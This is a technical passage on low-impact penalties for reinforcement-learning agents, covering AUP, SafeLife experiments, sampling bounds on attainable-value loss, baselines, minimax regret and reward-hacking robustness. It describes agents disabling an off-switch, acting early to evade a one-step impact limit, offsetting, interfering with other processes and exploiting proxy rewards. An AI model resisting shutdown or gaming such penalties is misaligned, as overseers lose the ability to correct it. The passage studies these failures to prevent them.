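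### SafeLife

These gridworlds have only dozens of states, whereas SafeLife, a benchmark that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), has billions. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells, and is scored separately on its reward and its side effects.

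Turner and colleagues tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks in 2020. In three of them, the agent earned reward for filling marked areas with grey cells, and in the fourth for removing red cells. The reward did not depend on the green patterns nearby. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically added 4 to the score.

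An agent could not learn a separate random reward for each of billions of states, so the experimenters used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the experimenters trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs each image, on what it saw. The autoencoder compressed each image to one number, which served as the reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximise that number, then trained on its task with the AUP penalty.

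| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Grey cells, easy version | 27.8% | Higher |
| Grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Grey cells, with random new yellow cells | 39% | 111% |
| Red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A much simpler penalty on every cell that differed from the start did better than AUP on side effects in the second and fourth tasks. On a map that hardly changes by itself, this penalty is close to the side-effect score. But the agent with this penalty earned less reward, and usually earned none when new cells appeared at random.

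The experimenters tested the agents on their training maps, usually eight at a time, and the results varied with the set of maps. Training on more maps tended to increase side effects, but AUP still scored better than the unpenalised agent for every number of maps tested.

Some runs used a linear reward class. The autoencoder compressed the image to 4, 16 or 64 numbers, which served as the features. The auxiliary reward was one draw from the class, a weighted sum of the features with random weights between 0 and 1. Side effects generally rose with the number of features, which Turner and colleagues attribute to the agent's difficulty in learning the values of more complex rewards. The draws covered little of the class because all the weights were positive. With 16 features, all-positive weights are one of 65,536 possible combinations of signs.

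Other runs used 2, 4 or 8 auxiliary rewards instead of one, with no clear gain. This surprised the experimenters, since more rewards had helped in the gridworlds. Part of the reason may be that these runs, as the paper describes them, kept the single-number encoding. Rewards that are positive multiples of the same number are the same goal at different scales, so an agent with eight rewards may have learned one goal eight times. The runs with longer encodings drew only one reward each, so the study doesn't show how well several draws from a class with many features would work.

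### Why so few rewards were enough

Turner and colleagues explain both results by saying that the attainable values of different goals are correlated. In 2019, they argued that if these values were unrelated, one would expect to need an enormous number of random rewards to find one that resembles "don't have side effects". Five were enough, which suggests that an action that harms one goal usually harms many. After SafeLife, they suspected that attainable value is heavily correlated across reward functions, and that destroying patterns therefore lowers attainable value for most of them.

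The mistakes in these tests fit this explanation. Once the crate is stuck in the corner, the agent can no longer reach any state where the crate is elsewhere. A random reward gives some value to those states, so attainable value changes under most random rewards.

Unloading a pallet in the corridor is a similar case. If each weight is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the probability of a loss of at least 2.75, half the worst case of 5.5, is 7/36. Only about one in 650 samples of 30 draws would contain no loss that large.

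The choice of rewards accounts for some of the correlation. If every state's reward is positive, ending an episode lowers the attainable value of every goal.

The SafeLife study also contains evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, that almost any goal can stand in for any other. In separate runs, the auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image, with no autoencoder. It reduced side effects by 48% in the task with random new cells, but only slightly in the other three. If the strong version were true, replacing the auxiliary reward should have made less difference. However, the agent may also have learned the values of the pixel reward less well.

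Turner and colleagues leave open why one reward was enough in SafeLife when the much smaller Options map needed about five. They also suspect that the penalty helped the agent learn its task, since agents with the penalty learned faster than those without it. If so, some of the improvement would not come from preserving attainable value.

The nearest thing to a replication comes from the same research group. In 2022, Turner and colleagues ran Options and Damage again, but scored the agents on goals revealed later. Each agent acted for ten steps without knowing the goal, and the score then added the best return it could still achieve. This test is more direct than counting crates in corners because it measures attainable value itself. Across 1,000 random rewards not seen in training, the AUP agent usually scored higher than the agent without a penalty, but not for every reward, so a result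 that holds on average can fail for particular goals.

Krakovna and colleagues tested a related method in 2020. Their agent received an extra reward for remaining able to complete future tasks. Each task was to reach a randomly chosen state, and they estimated the extra reward from a sample of ten tasks. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode for the version that did not interfere with other processes.

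| Test | No extra reward | Exact values | Values learned by a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest path | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box to push aside | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Puzzle with two boxes | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Puzzle with three boxes | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

With exact values, the agent avoided every side effect that the experimenters could test. Most of the remaining damage therefore came from errors in the learned values, not from using only ten tasks. Krakovna and colleagues assume that simple tasks can often represent more complex ones, since an agent that keeps two vases intact can also do a task that needs both. The three-state counterexample of Eysenbach and colleagues shows that simple tasks cannot always represent complex ones.

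*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating finished agents. It cites work by Li in which leading agents repeated a change to external data in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still pending or the system had delivered the request twice. Such tests identify specific failures, but they do not compare attainable values across a class of goals.

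### The odds of missing the locked workshop

In the hallway example, locking the workshop lowers the normalised attainable value of a goal with weights (w₁, w₂) by max(0, w₁ − 2|w₂|). The worst loss is 1, for an agent that wants only the tool. A designer might test the action with random goals, drawing each weight uniformly from −1 to 1.

The loss is positive when w₁ is greater than 2|w₂|. Inside the weight box, these weights form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1/2) and (1, −1/2). The triangle has area 1/2 and the box has area 4, so the probability that one draw gives a positive loss is 1/8.

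The weights that lose more than some amount t form a smaller triangle of the same shape, with each side 1 − t times as long. Therefore

P(loss > t) = (1 − t)²/8.

A goal loses at least 0.9, which is within 10% of the worst case, only if it falls in a triangle with 1/100 of the original area. This happens once in 800 draws.

| Number of draws | Chance that no draw finds any loss | Chance that no draw comes within 10% of the worst |
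|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 51% | 99.4% |
| 30 | 1.8% | 96.3% |

Five draws were enough in the gridworlds, but here five draws fail to reveal any loss about half the time. With thirty draws, a designer will almost always find some loss but seldom learn how large it can be. In half of all samples of thirty, the largest loss found is below about 0.57. The designer would need about 2,400 draws for a 95% chance of coming within 10% of the worst case.

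Averaging hides even more. The average loss is the integral of P(loss > t) from t = 0 to 1:

∫₀¹ (1 − t)²/8 dt = 1/24.

With a very large sample, AUP would therefore penalize the agent for a loss of about 0.04, although attainable value falls by 1 for one of the goals in the class. With five draws, the penalty is exactly zero about half the time.

### More features make the loss harder to find

To see the effect of more features, let d − 1 different supplies replace the electric charge. Without the workshop, the agent can choose for each supply whether to have 0 or 4 units per step. The workshop offers the tool and 2 units of every supply. With n = d − 1 supplies, locking it causes a loss of

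max(0, w₁ − 2(|w₂| + … + |w_d|)).

This is because 2 units of a supply with weight w_i are worth 2w_i. The better of 0 and 4 units is worth max(0, 4w_i), which is 2|w_i| more whatever the sign of w_i.

The worst loss is still 1, for the goal with weight 1 on the tool and 0 on every supply. The goals with any loss now form a d-dimensional pyramid. At a given w₁, the weights of the supplies must satisfy |w₂| + … + |w_d| < w₁/2, a region of volume w₁^n/n!, where n = d − 1. Integrating over w₁ from 0 to 1 gives 1/d!, and the whole box has volume 2^d. The chance that a randomly drawn goal has a loss is therefore 1/(2^d d!), and the average loss is 1/(2^d (d + 1)!).

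| Features | Draws that find a loss | Chance that 30 draws all miss it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 1.8% | 1/24 |
| 3 | 1 in 48 | 53% | 1/192 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,840 | 99.2% | 1/23,040 |
| 10 | 1 in 3.7 billion | Almost 100% | About 1/41 billion |

With ten features, a designer would need about 11 billion draws for a 95% chance of finding any loss at all.

This example is deliberately difficult, because the workshop is the best choice only for agents that care much more about the tool than about all the supplies together. Many losses don't become rarer as features are added. For example, if an action shuts the agent down and leaves every total at zero, almost every goal that had a positive attainable value loses it. The correlation hypothesis may be right about most accidents in ordinary environments, but relying on it would not protect against a loss like the workshop's.

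### What a sample without losses proves

Suppose a designer draws n goals and none of them loses more than the limit. If a share p of all goals did lose more, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the share.

| Goals drawn, none over the limit | Largest plausible share of goals over the limit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
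| 30 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of features, but it covers only the share of goals that lose too much, not how much they lose. In the workshop example with five features, 1,000 draws still miss the loss 77% of the time.

Sampling is well suited to estimating averages. In his dissertation, Turner describes the AUP penalty as an estimate, from random draws, of an average distance between the situations after the action and after the no-op. He also proves a sampling bound for the average attainable value. If normalised values lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of n independent draws is wrong by ε or more is at most

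2 exp(−2nε²).

The same inequality implies that 185 draws estimate the average change to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however many features there are. But a precise estimate doesn't help when the average is tiny, as it is for the workshop with five features.

A random sample can bound the worst case if the designer also knows how quickly the loss can change with the weights. By the argument for grids of weight vectors, changing every weight by at most η changes the loss by at most Mη, where M is the largest distance between a point of K and a point of L. If some goal loses D, every goal whose weights each differ from that goal's by less than D/M also loses something. These goals make up at least a share (D/2M)^d of the box.

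For the original workshop, where D = 1 and M = 4, the lower bound on the share is 1/64, and the true share is 1/8. With ten features and the same ratio of D to M, the bound is about one in a billion. The designer would need more than three billion draws without a loss to rule out a loss of size D with 95% confidence.

The gridworld and SafeLife experiments show that a penalty based on a few goals can prevent several kinds of accident, often with little reduction in task performance. The experiments don't bound the loss for goals outside the sample, and repeating them with a few dozen more random goals wouldn't either.

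### One well-chosen test for each corner

Choosing the test goals carefully works far better than drawing them at random. If an action only removes possibilities, the corner tests in Yang's *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* detect any loss with one weight vector per corner of L.

To find the test weights for a corner u of L, the designer solves a small linear program with one condition for every other corner u′:

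w·(u − u′) ≥ 1.

Any solution makes u the best point of L by a clear margin. Scaling w down to fit in the weight box reduces the margin, but u is still the only best point.

The original workshop example needs three tests.

| Corner | Test weights | Value before locking | Value after locking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store, (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Charging room, (0, 4) | (−1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Workshop, (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

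These three tests always find the loss, while thirty random goals miss it 1.8% of the time. The version with ten features has 513 corners, one for each of the 512 combinations of the nine supplies and one for the workshop, so 513 test rewards replace billions of random draws.

In general, no smaller number of tests is enough. Yang considers v actions that each lead to a different point in the plane, arranged so that every point is a corner and removing any one action causes a loss. A test weight vector can detect the removal of an action only if that action's point is the single best one for that vector, so each vector can detect at most one removal. Detecting every removal therefore takes at least v tests. Since even two features can produce a huge number of corners, the list of tests may be too long to use.

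The tests can also fail if an action adds possibilities as well as removing them. Suppose the action locks the workshop but opens a shed that offers the tool but no charging, (1, 0) per step. The goal with weights (1, 0) still attains 1, now in the shed, and the other two test goals still attain 0 and 4, so all three tests show no change. But the attainable value for a goal with weights (1, 1/4) falls from 1.5 in the workshop to 1 in either the shed or the charging room.

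With two or more features, for any finite list of test goals, whatever their weights, some action passes every test and still causes a loss. To construct one, take a corner u of L and weights v under which u is the only best point, where v is not a multiple of any weights on the list. Let K contain all the other corners of L. For each listed w under which u is best, add to K a point that scores the same as u under w but less under v. Moving from u at right angles to w, in a direction that lowers the score under v, gives such a point. No goal on the list then loses value, but the goal with weights v does, because every point of K scores less than u under v.

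For actions of this kind, the designer has to measure how far each corner of L is from K, using one linear program per corner. In the shed example, the corner (1, 2) is at ℓ1 distance 1/2 from K, which equals the loss that the three tests missed.

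## Choosing actions under a worst-case limit

A designer who can compute or bound the distance between K and L can have the agent refuse every action whose distance exceeds a limit ε, or have it subtract λ times the distance from its reward. The effect of either rule depends on what the agent compares its actions with, whether gains count as well as losses, and whose prospects K and L describe.

### A limit or a penalty

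Unloading a pallet in the corridor has a distance of 5.5. Under a hard limit of 5, the robot never unloads there, however much the delivery is worth. Under a penalty of λ times the distance, a robot that earns 1 per pallet unloads if λ is below 1/5.5, or about 0.18, and waits otherwise.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty because some tasks require irreversible changes. An agent must break eggs to make an omelette, and a rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid this however large the reward. A penalty can deter the agent from breaking a vase to save a little time and still let it break the eggs.

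But unlike a hard limit, a penalty can fail to constrain the agent when the reward is large enough. Suppose the no-op is the baseline, so waiting incurs no penalty. An agent that maximises its reward minus λ times the distance does at least as well as one that always waits. Its expected discounted sum of distances is therefore at most G/λ, where G is the largest possible gain in reward over always waiting. With G = 10 and λ = 2, the sum is at most 5. If a faulty reward function gives a million for some mistake, G is at least a million and the bound is useless.

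The designer also has to choose λ. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty on each map and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, a score that isn't available outside a test. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a large λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. The same procedure works for ε, starting from a strict limit.

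*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an intermediate approach, in which the agent maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities. In order of priority, they are: deference to humans, keeping the off-switch usable, truthfulness, low impact as in AUP, and the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that no task reward can outweigh a side effect, so the agent would not make the omelette if it could wait instead. If the task utility lies between −B and B, and every action with side effects scores −c or lower on the impact term, that term needs more than 2B/c times the weight of the task. With B = 1 and c = 0.01, the ratio is 200.

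### Small steps add up

For any three achievable sets A, B and C,

δ(A, C) ≤ δ(A, B) + δ(B, C).

This triangle inequality holds because, for each weight vector, the gap between the support functions of A and C is at most the gap between those of A and B plus the gap between those of B and C. Taking the maximum over weights preserves the inequality. If each of 100 steps changes the achievable set by at most 0.01, the 100 steps together change it by at most 1.

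Actions that each stay within the limit can still add up to a total change of 1. Suppose the workshop's tool wears down with each use, so that the best attainable rate of tool use falls from 1 to 0.99, then to 0.98, and so on. Each use stays within a limit of 0.01, but after 100 uses the tool is worthless. Comparing each step with the no-op doesn't detect the accumulated wear, because after 50 uses, for example, the no-op also leaves a half-worn tool.

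One remedy is to limit the sum of the changes that each step makes to the achievable set. Limiting this sum to 1 guarantees that the overall change from start to finish is at most 1. But the sum also counts changes that cancel out. An agent that walks back and forth between two rooms whose achievable sets differ by 0.01 reaches the limit after 100 moves, even though it ends where it began. The alternative is to compare each new state with the starting state. This ignores detours but creates other problems when the world changes by itself.

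When an action's outcome is random, the distance can miss a change even within one step. Suppose an action doubles the attainable rate of tool use with probability 1/2 and otherwise destroys the tool. The attainable rates were 0 to 1 before the action and are now either 0 to 2 or only 0. K averages over next states, so K is the same as after the no-op and the distance is zero. AUP also misses the change because it compares Q-values, which are averages too. Computing the distance for each possible next state and then averaging gives a change of 1 in the attainable rate.

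### What to compare an action with

Each baseline can go wrong in the corridor, where the achievable sets of the clear and blocked states are 5 apart for weights between −1 and 1.

Suppose the baseline is the starting state, in which the corridor is clear, and a driver later leaves a pallet there for a colleague to collect. The robot did not put the pallet there, but it incurs a distance of 5 at every step until the pallet is gone, so it has a reason to move it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. They tested for it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal equally fast whether or not it took the dish off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, agents with relative reachability or AUP penalties took the dish, whereas an agent with no penalty usually left it alone.

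The inaction baseline removes the motive to interfere, since the driver's pallet would have arrived even if the robot had never acted. Suppose instead that the corridor starts blocked and the robot's task is to clear it. The corridor would have stayed blocked without the robot, so clearing it leads to a penalty for a distance of 5 at every later step. Once the robot has collected its reward, it can end the penalty by unloading another pallet and blocking the corridor again. This failure is called offsetting, and it also occurs in the earlier example when the agent puts the vase back on the conveyor belt.

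Offsetting also depends on the deviation measure. In the vase test of Krakovna and colleagues, an agent penalized with undiscounted relative reachability did not offset when the penalty counted only losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurred no penalty for the agent to cancel.

The stepwise inaction baseline replaces only the latest action with a no-op. After the robot has cleared the corridor, waiting leaves it clear, so the distance is zero from then on. This baseline also suits a hard limit, because the no-op always satisfies it. With either of the other two baselines, the distance can exceed ε before the agent chooses an action, which may leave it with no permitted action.

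Turner and colleagues describe the three baselines as different assumptions about what keeps the world suitable for the right goal: its initial arrangement, the processes already under way, or processes that keep responding to what the agent does. The last of these assumptions allows for people reacting to the agent.

This approach still needs a sensible default action, or no-op. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment causes a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car loses no attainable value. Following the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define without referring to the task.

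### Gains, losses and the off-switch

Krakovna and colleagues tested the argument that counting gains keeps an agent from avoiding shutdown. With the inaction baseline, agents with relative reachability or AUP penalties disabled the off-switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. With the starting state as the baseline, no version disabled it, probably because disabling it is irreversible. The result did not hold in another test, where an interruption freezes the agent in place instead of ending the episode.

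A penalty on all change can hinder improvements that people want. If a robot clears a blocked corridor, the penalty treats the gain as if it were damage. In the winding-road example, counting gains under a hard limit would be dangerous. Steering keeps far more value attainable than crashing does, so the distance between the two outcomes is large and the limit forbids steering.

A designer can set separate limits on the directed distance from L to K (losses) and from K to L (gains). A strict limit on losses and a looser one on gains would let the robot improve its surroundings gradually, but would still prevent a sudden jump in what it can do.

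A theory that treats gains as good has the opposite danger. Turner and colleagues' 2022 assistant benefits from high attainable value until it learns its goal, but they warn that in some environments an agent should not maximise its own attainable value. An agent that does so may prevent people from correcting it, or wander so far that they can't easily reach it.

### Why one-step comparisons miss delayed effects

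Disabling an off-switch can produce only a small measured change in attainable value if the agent does it early enough. Turner and colleagues consider an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and a switch that will end the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. They calculate that the attainable value is 1/(1 − γ) if the agent disables the switch at once and γ/(1 − γ) if it waits one step. The difference is only 1 because the agent can still disable the switch after waiting. Comparing disabling the switch with actual shutdown would give a difference of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for γ = 0.996.

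The distance between achievable sets has the same problem. For example, suppose a courier robot can make at most one delivery per step, with γ = 0.9 and deliveries as the only feature. Someone will switch it off after its second step unless it disables the switch in one of the first two. It can't make a delivery during a step it spends disabling the switch or waiting.

| Decision | Attainable deliveries if it disables the switch | Attainable deliveries if it waits | Distance |
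|---|---|---|---|
| At step 1 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 8.1 | 0.9 |
| At step 2 | 0 to 9 | 0 | 9 |

In each row, discounting starts at the step of the decision. Under a limit of 2, the robot may disable the switch at step 1 but not at step 2, so it acts early.

A different feature would have revealed the effect of disabling the switch. Suppose the feature is whether the robot is running, and the robot cannot switch itself off. If it disables the switch at step 1, its discounted running time is always 10. If it waits, its discounted running time can be anything from 1.9 to 10. The distance is 8.1, which is the loss for the goal with weight −1, which rewards being off. If the class allows only non-negative weights, it excludes that goal and the distance is zero.

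The general remedy is to let more time pass before comparing. In the 2019 experiments, the planning agents simulated taking the action and then doing nothing until step 9, and compared the result with that of doing nothing throughout. The length of this rollout made little difference as long as it covered the relevant events. For the courier, two steps are enough, because by then the robot can still make deliveries worth 0 to 10 on one branch and is off on the other.

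A comparison at one fixed time still leaves out whatever happens later. Krakovna and colleagues instead average the attainable value along the whole no-op rollout, giving weight (1 − γ)γ^k to the state after k further steps. Achievable sets can be averaged with the same weights. The support function of a sum of sets is the sum of their support functions, so the distance between two averaged sets is exactly the largest change in averaged attainable value over the class. In the courier example, the averaged set runs from 0 to 10 if the robot disables the switch at step 1. If it waits, its set runs from 0 to 9 for one step and is 0 afterwards, so the averaged set runs from 0 to 0.9. Averaging raises the distance from 0.9 to 9.1.

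Rollouts require a model of what happens when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model, and their recursive method assumes a deterministic environment. Longer rollouts also make a poor no-op a worse baseline. On the winding road, a few steps without steering end in a crash on both branches, so a spill before the crash adds little to the measured difference between them.

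### Keeping options open and minimax regret

An older way to handle uncertain rewards is to find a single policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define the regret of a policy under a reward as the gap between its value and the attainable value. A minimax-regret policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret over a set of allowed rewards. If its worst-case regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any allowed reward.

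With linear rewards, this has a close geometric relation to the loss from an action. Let Φ be the agent's achievable set, and let the weights fill the dual unit ball. A policy with feature totals z has worst-case regret equal to the distance from z to the farthest point of Φ. So

minimax regret = min over z in Φ of max over y in Φ of ‖y − z‖,

largest loss = max over y in L of min over z in K of ‖y − z‖.

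Minimising regret and calculating attainable value take the minimum and maximum in opposite orders. An agent that minimises regret commits to z before it knows the goal, whereas under attainable value it chooses z afterwards.

In the hallway, the achievable totals form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2). The point (0, 2) minimizes the maximum ℓ1 distance to the other points in the triangle, and its worst-case regret is 2. The agent reaches it by choosing the store or the charging room with equal probability. This plan never uses the workshop, so locking the workshop would not change it, although that would remove all attainable value under the goal that rewards only the tool. An agent that preserves options leaves the workshop open and has no regret if it learns the goal before it has to commit to a room.

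Regan and Boutilier contrast minimax regret with the more common maximin criterion, which selects the policy with the best worst-case value. They consider maximin too conservative because a policy's worst case may come from rewards under which no policy could have done well. In the hallway, with weights of either sign, maximin selects the store. The store's value is 0 under every goal, but its regret is 4 when the goal is charge.

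Preserving options helps only if the agent learns its goal in time. In 2022, Turner and colleagues compared the agent to a driver who waits near many likely passengers between customers. If the agent never learns its goal, their theorem implies that it can do no better than maximise the average reward.

Computing minimax regret is NP-hard, a result that Oh and Kim (2012) credit to Xu and Mannor in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*. Regan and Boutilier's exact method alternates between two programs. A linear program proposes a policy, then a mixed integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair, finds the reward under which that policy does worst. The method usually needs few rounds, but the mixed integer program can be slow. Oh and Kim instead move between neighbouring regions of reward space to list every policy that is uniquely best for some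 allowed reward. Their algorithm's running time grows linearly with the number of such policies, but that number can be very large.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study a compromise between committing to one policy and replanning freely. A designer prepares k policies, learns which of several possible environments is real, and then picks the best one. The environments can differ in their transitions as well as their rewards. If the policies must be deterministic and memoryless, the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1. The proof gives each clause of a logical formula its own environment, so that a policy with zero regret corresponds to an assignment that satisfies every clause.

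The KAPS algorithm proved its answer optimal on 9 of 13 single-policy problems within five minutes, compared with 3 for an earlier exact method. Across six kinds of benchmark, adding a second policy consistently reduced regret the most, and in two of them it removed regret entirely. Regret also falls in the hallway as policies are added. One policy leaves a regret of 2. Preparing one policy for the store and one for the charging room lowers it to 1, and adding a third for the workshop lowers it to 0.

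These results are encouraging for keeping a few plans available. But each of the 13 problems had at most 20 environments, all of which the designer knew in advance, whereas a weight box contains infinitely many rewards.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) apply the maximin idea to neural-network agents. They assume that the designer's proxy reward has correlation r with the true reward on the states and actions that a trusted reference policy visits. The agent maximises its value under the worst reward that has this correlation with the proxy.

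The worst case has a formula. Let P be the policy's average proxy reward, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy's occupancy measure has moved from the reference policy's. With the true reward scaled in the same way, the policy improves on the reference policy by at least

rP − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − P²).

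For r = 0.6 and P = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.6 if χ² = 1 but falls to −1 if χ² = 5. A high proxy score therefore guarantees little if the agent had to behave very differently from the reference policy to get it.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a set of rewards this broad can make the agent too cautious. Their second version allows only non-negative weighted sums of known features. They compared both versions with occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), an earlier method that penalises the same departure from the reference policy but relies on a single proxy reward. The returns below use the scale of the reference policy, and the "any reward" column excludes runs that reach states and actions the reference policy never visits.

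| Environment | Method | True reward | Worst case, any reward | Worst case, linear in proxy's features | Worst case, linear in true reward's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | ORPO | 16.9 | −19,600 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| Traffic | Max-min | 12.7 | −268 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Traffic | Linear max-min | 16.5 | −11,900 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic | ORPO | −1.0 | −5,310,000 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Pandemic | Max-min | 1.3 | −63 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
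| Pandemic | Linear max-min | 3.7 | −682,000 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

In the traffic task, guarding against every correlated reward reduced the true reward by about a quarter, while guarding only against linear ones reduced it by almost nothing. The same ORPO policy has a worst-case score of −19,600 over all correlated rewards and −0.69 over linear ones, so nearly all of the larger figure comes from rewards that are not linear in the listed features.

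The last column shows results for a mistaken feature list. The traffic proxy used vehicle speed where the true reward used commuting time. Once the worst case could include commuting time, the linear method fell from 0.20 to −0.12, below the general method. In the pandemic task, where the proxy omitted political cost, the linear method also fell but stayed above the general one.

This is evidence about choosing one policy, and none of these agents tried to keep other goals attainable. It does show that using a linear class of reward functions can make worst-case training much less restrictive, but it depends on having the right features.

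### Whose attainable value to preserve

So far, K and L have described what the agent itself can still do. A capable agent can repair damage that no one else could, so it may measure little harm. If the corridor robot could always shift a pallet on the first try, unloading would lower its attainable value for a clear corridor by only 0.9 instead of 4.5. A pedestrian who can't move pallets loses 9 if the robot unloads and leaves, however strong the robot is.

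The distance can instead be measured between the pedestrian's achievable sets. The proof assumes only that the feature totals a person can achieve form a convex set, so the largest change in the pedestrian's attainable value is again a Hausdorff distance. Computing it requires a model of what the pedestrian can do and how the agent will behave in the meantime.

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) train agents to take others into account. In their main setting, the agent finishes its task and then others act in the state it leaves behind. The agent has a probability distribution over the others' possible value functions. It receives an extra reward based on either the average value, the lowest value, or an average that gives no credit for raising a value above its starting level.

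The difference shows in an example where several agents enter a grid at different places and want to play with the same doll. If the first agent maximises the average value for the others, it leaves the doll near most of them. If it maximises the lowest value, it minimises the distance for whoever is farthest away. If it gets no credit for gains, it leaves the doll where it was, since moving it would make things worse for one of them.

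In another test, two agents working at the same time needed the only key to a factory. When the first agent gave the second's reward no weight, it left with the key and received a reward of −24, while the second received −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's reward by 1 and raised the second's to −33. The first agent returned the key whenever it gave the second's reward a weight above 1/90. A measure of the first agent's own options could easily miss this harm, because an agent that keeps the key can still use it.

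The worst-case version from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues measures the lowest level of value rather than the largest loss. If one person is badly off whatever the agent does, that person sets the minimum, and harming anyone better off may not change it. Measuring the largest loss would capture that harm, but it requires comparing losses on different people's scales. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list such comparisons as a general problem, and they leave open where a realistic distribution over value functions would come from. Their extra reward can also give an agent a reason never to finish, because it penalizes harm to others only when the agent stops.

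Restricting the weights of everyone's linear goals to the same box imposes a common scale, so the measure does not distinguish a person who cares intensely from one who cares a little. A designer could take the largest distance over several people, which would give each of them a veto.

### Goals that nobody holds

One extreme goal often determines whether a worst-case limit allows an action. For unloading a pallet, that goal has weights (1, −1), rewarding a clear corridor and penalising the robot for doing its job. Under a limit of 5, the robot cannot unload the pallet because of this goal, though it could if the only goal were a clear corridor. If nobody holds the extreme goal, the limit prevents useful work without protecting anyone. The distance does not depend on how many people hold a goal, and with enough features almost any action will greatly reduce attainable value for some combination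 of weights.

A designer might base the choice on such a goal because they do not know which goals people hold. Even if a goal looks artificial, people may hold goals close to it. Perhaps nobody wants only the workshop's tool, with weights of exactly (1, 0), but a person with weights (1, 0.1) still loses 0.8 when the workshop closes.

The calculation also produces the worst-case weights, which a designer can inspect. Liu and colleagues use these weights to see which features of a proxy an agent could exploit. Regan and Boutilier use the worst case to choose questions for the person whose reward is uncertain, such as whether the reward for a given state and action is at least some number. They report finding near-optimal policies even when the reward remains largely imprecise.

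For the pallet, the designer would ask whether anyone objects to unloading. If no one does, the weight on pallets cannot be negative, the largest loss drops to 4.5, and unloading is allowed under the limit of 5. For the workshop, the designer would ask whether anyone might want the tool and care little about charge. If someone might, the loss is real, and random test goals usually understate it. If the designer wrongly concludes that no one would, the limit no longer protects the people who do.
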